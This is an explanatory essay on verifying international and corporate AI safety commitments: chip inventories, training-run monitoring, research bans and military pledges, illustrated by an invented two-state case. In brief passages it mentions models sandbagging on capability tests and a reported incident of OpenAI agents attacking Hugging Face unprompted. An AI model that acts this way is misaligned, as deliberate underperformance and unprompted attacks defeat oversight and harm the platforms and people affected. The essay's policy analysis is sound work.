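# Bundling Verified and Unverifiable Commitments in AI Safety Agreements

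## What does it mean to bundle verified and unverifiable commitments?

An AI safety agreement is a set of promises that states or AI companies make to one another about how they will build and use artificial intelligence. Some promises concern things an outsider can count or inspect, such as the chips in a data centre, while others concern things an outsider can barely see, such as the work of a small research team. Bundling means putting both kinds in one agreement, so that the parties adopt, keep or end them together. Few writers have asked directly whether bundling is a good idea for AI, and most of the relevant evidence comes from nuclear and biological arms control and from economic theories of bargaining and contracts.

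An invented case helps. Two rival states, Norland and Estmark, both have large AI industries, and each fears that their race will end in systems neither can control. They negotiate a text with four clauses:

1. The inventory clause: each state declares every site that holds a large stock of AI chips, and how many chips are there.
2. The training clause: each state declares every training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computing, and lets the other side monitor it.
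3. The research clause: each state stops work on certain algorithms, the methods that get more capability out of the same chips.
4. The military clause: each state keeps humans in charge of military decisions.

The example is close to real proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, including clauses like the example's on inventory, training and research. It would allow clusters bigger than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored facilities. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal. The military clause resembles the promise that the United States, France and the United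 Kingdom made in August 2022 to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

### What Norland can see of Estmark

Chips are relatively easy to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI chips are physical, countable and made by a very concentrated supply chain. Norland therefore knows roughly how many chips Estmark should own. If Estmark has bought a million and inspectors can account for 950,000, it can be hiding at most 50,000, unless it has a secret factory or a smuggling route. The training clause depends on the same count, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and monitors who know where the chips are can ask what each cluster is doing.

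Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less worried about the missing technology because they think physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for it.

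The research clause has no comparable check. Estmark can open a laboratory to inspectors and give a convincing account of what the staff do, but it cannot easily show that it has kept its promise that no other team is doing the banned work elsewhere. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof: demonstrating that something exists is often simple, but demonstrating that it doesn't may take a mass of evidence and still fail to convince. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would back their research bans with interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Those might well expose a careless programme, or one that its own staff dislike, but thirty discreet and loyal researchers would be much harder to find.

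The military clause has a different weakness. Estmark could show Norland a drone that needs human permission to fire, then install different software the next day. It could also leave the drone unchanged and have a remote automated system send the permission. An inspection thorough enough to rule out such tricks would probably expose the weapon's design, so Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work. Even a perfect view of the hardware would not show whether the officer is deciding anything or just approving what the machine recommends. For nuclear weapons in particular, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly concludes that states are unlikely to agree to limits on AI, because verification would remain daunting even under highly intrusive arrangements.

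### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is gathering information about what a party does. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party keeps a commitment. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach. Norland's inspectors are monitoring when they count the chips at an Estmark data centre and find 4,000 missing. Norland's government is verifying when it concludes that the gap is a breach rather than a clerical error, and enforcing if it then cuts off chip exports. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre on verification, warns that verification cannot substitute for credible enforcement. Verification alone will not deter a state that doesn't mind getting caught.

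No verification system detects every violation, so negotiators have had to decide how much verification is enough. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines verification as adequate if it is intrusive enough to convince the signatories that any militarily significant cheating would be detected in time to cancel the advantage. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that American negotiators applied much the same standard with Moscow. They quote Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, who told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed.

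How much doubt to accept is a political choice, and governments argue over it internally and with each other. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says that if total certainty is unobtainable, the central question is how much evasion would matter militarily. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, which put more weight on on-site inspections. For AI, Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware. Whether the uncovered 20% is acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose.

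A commitment is verified if the agreement provides a working way to detect significant violations in time to respond. It is unverifiable if the other parties could not reliably detect a violation with the means they have. In the example, the inventory and training clauses could become verified once the inspectors and equipment are in place, but the research and military clauses mostly could not.

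### Two senses of "verifiable"

Arms control specialists and economists use "verifiable" differently. In arms control, a commitment is verifiable if the other party can detect a breach. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write and enforce agreements, a fact is verifiable only if a third party such as a court can establish it. Contract theorists call a fact "observable but not verifiable" if the parties can see it but can't prove it to a third party. For example, a restaurant owner and her chef may both know that the cooking has got worse, but neither could prove it to a judge, so a contract that ties the chef's pay to the quality of the food is hard to enforce in court. The owner can still decline to renew the contract.

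States face the same gap between detecting a breach and proving it. Suppose an intercepted phone call convinces Norland's intelligence service that an Estmark laboratory has resumed banned research. Estmark denies everything, and Norland can't release the recording without exposing how it got it, so it has no evidence to present to a tribunal.

Which sense applies depends on who punishes violations. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set up no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the rules, as Podvig and Woolf explain. Each side judged the other's compliance for itself and took its complaints to a joint commission. Under such an arrangement, the intercepted call is enough for Norland to act on. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, can only report what it finds. Its board can then refer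 a suspected violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes. In that case, the evidence has to persuade governments outside the dispute. If Norland and Estmark hand disputes to an arbitrator, or need allies to join in sanctions, their evidence has to meet the economists' stricter test. A tip from inside a secret laboratory often won't meet it, though chip counts at a declared site probably could.

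### A matter of degree

How verifiable a commitment is depends on the chance of detecting a breach, how long detection takes, and how often the monitoring raises a false alarm. Dividing clauses into verified and unverifiable is therefore convenient but slightly misleading.

If Norland's monitoring has a probability d of uncovering a given breach in any one month, the probability of uncovering it within n months is 1 − (1 − d)^n. With d at 10%, Norland has a 92% chance of catching a breach that takes two years to benefit the violator, but only a 47% chance if the breach takes six months. Monitoring that is adequate against slow breaches may therefore be inadequate against fast ones. States may also negotiate the length of the delay before inspection. Harack and colleagues note that a state under inspection may prefer to open its records late to protect its secrets, while the inspecting state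 wants the delay kept short.

How much a report of cheating is worth depends on how often monitoring raises false alarms. Suppose Norland initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Estmark is cheating. On the inventory clause, inspections raise an alarm 90% of the time if Estmark cheats and 5% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of cheating to 67%, and a clean report lowers it to about 1%. On the research clause, Norland relies on rumours and interviews, which raise an alarm 30% of the time if Estmark cheats and 10% of the time if it doesn't. An alarm then raises the probability to only 25%, and a clean report lowers it to only 8%. These figures are invented, but in general, when monitoring is weak, a clean report provides little reassurance and an accusation is more likely to be wrong than right.

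A commitment can also become more or less verifiable while its wording stays the same. New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits anyway, but Wasil and colleagues note that the loss of verification made it harder to confirm that they did. Verification can also become easier, as in the five-year forecast for data-centre rules.

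### Four ways to bundle

The loosest way to bundle commitments is to put them all in one agreement. Norland and Estmark must then sign all four clauses or none. After signature, the clauses may have little to do with one another if the drafters let a state leave the military clause and stay in the rest. If the drafters make no provision for this, treaty law links the clauses. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the injured party to suspend or end it, in whole or in part. Estmark could therefore lose the chip inspections as well after a serious breach of the research clause.

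Legal conditionality is a tighter form of bundling, in which one clause binds only if another does. Its effect depends on which clause is conditional. If the duty to declare chips lapses whenever the research stop breaks down, either state could abandon its declarations by claiming to suspect a violation, since neither can establish whether the other has kept the stop. If instead the research stop binds only while inspectors can confirm the chip declarations, both states can check whether the condition is met, and the duty to declare chips survives a collapse of the research stop.

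A third way to bundle commitments is to sequence them, so that one clause takes effect after another. SIPRI's *Verification* describes an early case, the American plan that Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, with controls that would come into effect in stages. The first important disarmament dispute with the Soviet Union was more about how those controls would relate to eliminating the weapons than about the amount of inspection. Norland and Estmark might declare their chips in the first year, open their training runs once the monitoring equipment exists, and only then start the research stop and the military pledge. Each could withdraw before relying on a promise it can't check, though the dangerous research would continue in the meantime. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, offers some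 support for starting small, noting that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

The fourth way to bundle commitments is enforcement linkage, which needs no drafting. Norland responds to a breach of one clause by withdrawing cooperation on another, for instance by expelling Estmark's chip inspectors because it believes the banned research has resumed. Even if the four clauses were in four separate treaties, they could still collapse together. Governments also link unrelated disputes in this way. Vladimir Putin's main stated reason for suspending New START was Western support for Ukraine.

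### The dispute

Although neither Norland nor Estmark can check the research clause, both have a practical reason to want it, because the banned research could weaken the training clause. The training clause is a proxy commitment, a checkable limit that stands in for something the parties can't check directly, in this case how capable the models are. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SALT treaties of the 1970s similarly counted missile launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without inspections that Moscow refused. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues stress that the capability a developer can get from a fixed amount of training computation rises quickly as algorithms improve. If the banned research continues in secret, a computing limit that was strict in the first year could be loose by the fourth.

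The argument for linkage is that it gives the parties a stronger reason to keep unverifiable promises. If the research clause stood alone, Estmark would risk little beyond embarrassment by breaching it. If Estmark would also lose its view into Norland's data centres, even a modest chance of exposure might deter it.

Critics have two somewhat different worries. The first is false credibility. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a state may use a verification system to claim a "clean bill of health" it hasn't earned, and a package invites a version of this, because honest chip counts can make an unchecked research promise look checked. Baker is more doubtful that anyone would be fooled, because experts scrutinise high-stakes verification systems closely and would probably recognise a weak one. He worries instead that states which know the checks are weak have more reason to cheat before the other side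 does. The second is contagion, in which a suspicion about research that nobody can confirm or dispel could bring down chip inspections that were working.

Few people on either side think states should refuse every promise they can't check. American law requires a verification assessment when a president submits a treaty to the Senate. Writing about this requirement, the Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises an administration to admit when an agreement can't be effectively verified. The United States can still pursue the agreement if it judges that to be in its interest.

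## Which AI commitments can be verified, and which must be taken on trust?

Norland could start checking Estmark's declared chip stocks almost at once. Checking what those chips compute would probably take several years of investment in equipment and access. For the foreseeable future, Norland would have to take Estmark's word about small research teams, the seriousness of its safety work and most military uses of AI.

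This sorting rests mainly on three technical surveys. Harack and colleagues wrote one for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Scher and Thiergart wrote another for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the third, is a working paper from the think tank RAND, for which Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about how a state could oversee work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. The surveys don't share a scale, so some placings below are judgements.

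| Commitment | When others could check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the number and location of chips | Now | Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and compare totals with sales records. |
| Do no large training run on declared chips | After investment | Monitors must account for nearly all the chips' work without copying secrets. |
| Run only the declared workloads in a data centre | After investment | Power readings show broad types of work, but confirming a particular computation takes new equipment. |
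| Test models for dangerous abilities | After investment | Secure hardware could show which model took the test, though the tests are still immature. |
| Keep model weights secure | After investment | A sealed and monitored building could show that no weights leave, but not that nobody copied them earlier. |
| Have no large undeclared sites | After investment | States must track chips from factory to disposal and trace those already sold. |
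| Do no small-scale or algorithmic research of a banned kind | Not in the foreseeable future | The work needs few people and few chips. |
| Make a serious effort on safety | Not in the foreseeable future | Inspectors can see budgets, but not whether the work is any good. |
| Limit military use | Not in the foreseeable future | Software changes quickly, and a thorough inspection exposes the weapon. |

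### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if states opened their data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, and cameras would show whether anyone removed any. They would track the chips rather than search for secret buildings, because developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites.

There are many chips to check. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million in 2023. Norland could check random samples from the factory to the scrapyard instead of inspecting every chip, and it could exempt people who own only a few. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to check because someone has to find out where they went.

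Chips might eventually report their own locations, so inspectors wouldn't have to enter the building. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. If Estmark extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

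### How to check a declared training run

Even if Norland knows that a hall contains 20,000 chips, it still has to find out what they are being used for. Power consumption gives a hint, because training a model and answering users' questions tend to draw power differently. However, a state that wanted to hide a training run could disguise the pattern, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that such outside measurements would be enough.

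Harack and colleagues propose two pieces of infrastructure to solve this. One is purpose-built verification hardware in the network equipment that carries data between chips. It computes "cryptographic commitments" from the passing data, short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. If Estmark later hands over the data, anyone can confirm that it matches the strings. The device has a narrow job and doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could inspect it closely or even make it together. They couldn't easily do this with an AI chip, which is far more complex and full of trade secrets.

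The other piece is a mutually verified data centre. Norland and Estmark would build and guard it together, and neither could read the data inside. Norland could run its tests on Estmark's model there, and only the results would leave.

Suppose Estmark declares a three-month training run on 20,000 chips. Combining the methods in the surveys, the check might go as follows:

1. Both states inspect the hall's hardware and cabling, then monitor them continuously so that nobody can add an unrecorded connection.
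2. Estmark writes a training plan, which sets out the data, the algorithm, the settings and the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Software in the mutually verified data centre checks the plan for anything the agreement forbids, such as data on biological weapons. If the plan passes, a digital licence unlocks the chips.
3. During the run, the verification hardware records commitments to the data passing between the chips, and Estmark saves regular snapshots of the model. Software can test the snapshots for dangerous abilities, but only with quick, automated tests.
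4. Norland picks segments of the run at random. Estmark supplies the data and snapshots for those segments to the mutually verified data centre, where computers confirm that they match the commitments and then repeat the training. The result should match Estmark's next snapshot, apart from small differences due to hardware noise.
5. Norland tests the finished model inside the same data centre and learns only whether it passed.
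6. Norland adds up the work it has confirmed and compares the total with what 20,000 chips could have done in three months.

The random checks in step 4 are efficient. If Estmark has falsified 1% of the segments, 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one false segment, however long the run is. To catch the falsification, the computers must also detect a false segment when they repeat it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, and they list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

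Step 6 is hard because small errors matter. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43 million chip-hours. If Norland can account for 95% of them, about 2.2 million are missing. Assuming that an H100 manages around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, those missing hours could supply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues bans training runs. A 5% error might be tolerable for an agreement that restricts only the very largest models, but it would be far too big for that draft.

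Harack and colleagues say that companies could design, build and deploy verification hardware outside the AI chip in perhaps as little as several months of focused effort, while a new feature inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. The whole system would take longer than a single device, and they want serious work to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before anyone relies on it. They also say that many questions remain open about the cost, difficulty and time of installing the network hardware at scale, so "several months" is best read as an optimistic lower bound.

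A cruder option avoids looking at the computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and make sure nobody changes them. Estmark would reveal almost nothing, but it couldn't use those chips for legitimate work that needs fast connections between groups.

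### Six layers of checks, and three opinions about them

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did Estmark carry out the declared work as described? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does Estmark have other chips? A cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to catch, so the system is only about as good as its weakest answer. The six steps above address the first three questions but not the fourth.

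They then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

1. Security features in the AI chips could record what each chip computes. These offer the clearest view, but Norland may not trust the company that made the chips, and attackers have often broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing 4 million H100s because of a flaw would cost about $120 billion.
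2. Network taps could copy a sample of the data moving between chips. To capture all of it, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.
3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs, and trusted computers could repeat parts of the work. Because the sensors only observe the chips from outside, they leave a margin of error.
4. Whistleblower programmes could give staff regular private contact with inspectors, and offer rewards. Their success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.
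5. Interviews could expose inconsistent stories, unless the staff are good at lying.
6. National intelligence agencies could spy without anyone's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. Third countries, though, may struggle to check what an agency claims to have found.

The layers can strengthen one another. For example, sabotaging a chip design takes people, and one of them might reveal it. Still, Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

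The three surveys disagree about how far verification can rely on people. Scher and Thiergart say whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and useful for a wide range of commitments. Baker and colleagues like the simplicity of these methods but call their reliability unclear. Harack and colleagues, the most sceptical, would use staff-based checks alongside hardware but would not make an agreement depend on them, partly because an employee who can answer an inspector's questions can also give away secrets.

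The surveys also disagree about today's chips. Some chips already include "confidential computing", a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think this could allow verification to start quickly on an important share of the world's AI chips. The other two surveys doubt that current versions would withstand a well-funded state. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions. The sceptics have the better evidence, since they describe mostly individuals and small teams breaking large companies' products, whereas chips used to verify a treaty would have to withstand a government.

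Scher and Thiergart are also more hopeful than Harack and colleagues about what could be ready in the near term, even though they say most of the methods they describe require years of research. They expect inspectors with generous access to substitute for those methods in the meantime, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on protecting even military secrets.

Practical tests have been modest. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety evaluations without exposing private data. A security company has also released open-source software that produces a limited certificate of how a model was trained. The pilot shows that willing partners can use the technology, but not that it would stop a partner trying to cheat. Funding has been small too. Grants for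 one leading type of verification hardware, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, came to $4.1 million in 2024, and a funder expected to spend a further $2–10 million on related work in 2025. By August 2026 little had changed. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary from AI Frontiers, argues that states could verify a slowdown straight away without privacy-preserving tools. It doesn't claim that these tools can resist a hostile government.

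### Model tests and model weights

Suppose Norland and Estmark promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties. Estmark might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Norland might steal Estmark's model during the test, or Estmark might steal Norland's questions. And the test might not measure the danger.

Better hardware addresses the first two problems. A secure environment could confirm that the model being tested has the same code and weights as the one in use, and let only the result out. The third problem is scientific. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open challenges. Whether a promise can be verified therefore depends heavily on its wording. "Run these tests on every large model" could become a verified commitment, but "release only safe models" could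 not, because nobody yet has a reliable test for safety.

Weight security is similar. A state might promise to protect a model's weights from theft, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Harack and colleagues describe sealed data centres in which monitors would notice any model leaving the premises. Inspectors can check the seals and cables, but they can't establish that nobody copied the weights before the building was sealed. They may also miss a spy with legitimate access who memorises an algorithm rather than copying a file. Everyday security habits are easier to verify. Baker and colleagues' whistleblower programmes would be well suited to detecting whether most employees at a company ignored an obvious rule, such as a ban on personal laptops in certain rooms.

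### What stays hidden

Large undeclared sites are difficult but not impossible to find. A secret data centre needs chips, electricity, cooling and builders. Satellite images might show the building or its heat, and suppliers' records might show unusual purchases. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Estmark could put the site underground or underwater, but it would then need specialist contractors, any of whom could inform on it. These methods work best if states have tracked the chips from the start.

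Small projects are harder to verify. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months, because anything smaller can fall within the margin of error, and policing it would mean intruding on ordinary computers. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A run could therefore be illegal but too small for these methods to catch reliably.

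Research on algorithms can be even smaller in scale. A team might test an idea on a few dozen chips, and the resulting code takes up no physical space.

Drafters can keep part of the research clause by banning the use of a method in large declared training runs rather than research on it. Even if Norland can't see an Estmark team studying the method, it could eventually tell whether Estmark has used it in such a run, because the training plan has to include the algorithm. Harack and colleagues give the example of a ban on methods that produce AI agents able to plan over long periods. Banning only the use of a method would let secret research continue but make it harder to exploit at scale.

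Staff might still expose a secret programme. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Projects of that size have many potential whistleblowers, though they may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

The surveys barely cover safety effort, and nobody can inspect whether a company is trying its best. If an agreement required each developer to devote, for instance, 20% of its computing to safety, inspectors could probably check that figure with the same methods that account for other workloads, but the developer would still decide what to call safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents, but it also improves the product. AI Frontiers suggests judging results instead, by allowing training that improves specific safety measures as long as it doesn't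 greatly increase the model's general abilities. That would be easier to check, though developers might then train their models to do well on the measures and neglect everything else.

Military use combines several of these problems. An agreement could ban weapons data from the training of very large models, and inspectors could eventually check compliance. However, Baker and colleagues point out that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and they do not expect states to be able to monitor small models. Once a general-purpose model exists, a military could use the same copy to schedule lorry repairs and to choose targets.

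### Why more access is not a simple answer

Norland could check more of Estmark's promises if its inspectors could go anywhere and read anything. Estmark would refuse, because a hostile inspector could use the same access against it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and use it to explain why states seldom limit their weapons even when both sides would gain.

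If Norland needs at least an amount of access m to trust the agreement, and Estmark will allow at most M before it fears for its security, they can agree only if m is no greater than M. Better verification technology helps by lowering m, since inspectors can learn what they need from less access, or by raising M, since each inspection reveals fewer of Estmark's secrets.

Harack and colleagues apply the trade-off to AI and give examples from other areas. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack him. Negotiators never agreed on a formal verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, in part because inspectors would have had to look closely at civilian biotechnology companies and might have learned their trade secrets.

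The trade-off is worse when an inspection reveals more sensitive information. Counting chips at a commercial data centre reveals very little, but a rival that counts them at a military base may learn what to bomb. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could keep their chips in monitored containers and move the containers to secret locations, so that a rival could check the contents without knowing where they were. The trade-off also weakens if spies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

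Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop the idea in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which is about technologies with both civilian and military uses. They look at how easily an outsider can distinguish the two, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more information when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreement is hardest when both are true.

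This is discouraging for AI. A data centre serving a bank can look much like one serving an air force, and one building may serve both. Chips are a partial exception, because inspectors can recognise AI chips without knowing what they are used for. That helps to explain why so many proposals start with hardware and why the clauses about behaviour are much weaker.

### Could states verify a slowdown now?

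An AI Frontiers commentary proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection" as a way to avoid the technical problems. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could question staff, visit data centres, and use AI systems to search the records for suspicious activity. The commentary argues that this would require no new inventions and would be enough to enforce detailed rules, including limits on using AI to develop better AI.

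Inspectors could plausibly verify commitments about declared work at known companies. A large training run occupies thousands of chips and many people for months, and a company would struggle to conceal one from inspectors who could read its internal messages and walk around its data centres. This argument extends Scher and Thiergart's case for physical inspections.

The inspectors would still depend on the company's own records. If a government ordered the company to cheat, managers could move the banned work to a separate system and show the inspectors clean logs. Baker and colleagues design their hardware checks for this situation, in which the chip designer, the data-centre owner and the developer may all be colluding against the inspector. Human inspectors would make this deception harder and riskier, but AI Frontiers offers no trial or estimate of how often they would catch it.

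Its answer to the secrecy problem is that states can already steal most of what AI companies know. Staff change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe employees or break into networks. If that is right, inspections would give away little. But a state that could steal this information may not have done so yet. A rival that steals an occasional document still can't follow every experiment as it happens, and inspectors would take their knowledge home if the agreement collapsed. The leading state would lose more from this, so it has more reason to refuse.

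AI Frontiers compares its plan to the American and Russian inspections that counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Those inspections show that rivals will sometimes accept foreigners at very sensitive sites. But inspectors can count warheads without seeing how they work. Letting outsiders read a laboratory's code and messages is closer to sharing weapon designs, because it shows them how the laboratory's models work.

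Hidden projects are the other weak point. AI Frontiers would require the main chip companies to hand over their production and sales records, which would be compared with the declared stock of chips, with satellite images and electricity data as a further check. This could reveal a large gap, but it wouldn't find a small team with a modest number of chips, and an undeclared government laboratory would have no inspectors. Norland and Estmark could probably soon start verifying a slowdown at their best-known companies, if both were willing to expose those companies' methods, but they could not verify that all the dangerous research had slowed down.

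## What have governments and AI companies agreed so far, and who checks it?

In the agreements announced so far, the leading AI companies have made voluntary promises about how they test, guard and oversee their models, and the United States and China have reached a few short understandings about human control and emergency communication. These agreements leave out the clauses that would be easiest to verify. No company or government has promised the others to declare its chips or to let a rival follow a training run, as Norland and Estmark would. Outsiders could check parts of most of the existing commitments, but only Anthropic has let in people whose job is to check them.

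### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The right-hand column below is a judgement about who could check each commitment.

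| Promise | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outsiders | The outside testers, but only for the tests they took part in |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | The recipients, who know what they received but not what the company held back |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Nobody without access to the company's security systems |
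| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Anyone, by looking up the reward scheme |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Anyone with the technical skill to test the output |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Anyone can see that a report exists, but not whether it is complete |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | Anyone can read published research, but only staff know how much power the teams have |
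| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Anyone can see the projects, but the companies promised no particular amount |

The White House created no mechanism to monitor these commitments, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to judge compliance from what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

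The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero in that area.

These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. For the other commitments, a zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. Companies have a decent reason not to describe how they secure their model weights, since the description could help a thief. Suppose half the companies protect their weights well, one in five of those publishes the details, and no company with weaker protection does. A zero then lowers the probability that a company protects its weights well from 50% to only 44%. For public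 reporting, however, a zero means that the company broke its commitment, unless the researchers missed a document.

The 17% score for weight security includes companies that scored zero. The category had three indicators, so the five companies that scored any points must have earned about 8 of a possible 15 between them. Some of the others hardly develop models of their own and have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the commitments, which asked companies in very different businesses to make the same promises.

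High scores are uncertain too, because the evidence comes from the companies. A persuasive web page about a weak security programme could earn the same point as a page about a good one. The companies' actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 54%.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months. This would help with most of the eight promises. It would help less with weight security, because a company shouldn't publish the most convincing evidence, so someone would have to review it privately.

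### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic has also made promises on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

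Anthropic got out of the old pledge without cheating, because it had written the policy itself and nobody else had to agree to a new version. Detecting violations, the main worry with a treaty, matters little when whoever made a promise can publicly rewrite it.

The new condition is also hard for outsiders to apply. They would need to know how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends partly on competitors' unreleased models, and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and outsiders have started to examine them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds.

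### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious check on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

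His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company admits embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its models and its training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
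3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

The first step is itself a means of verification, and Amodei calls it the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. The second step depends on verification, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have too. The third depends on it even more, because the parties trust each other less, but here Amodei only warns that the difficulty of verifying compliance should be taken seriously. He adds that the steps needn't happen strictly in order.

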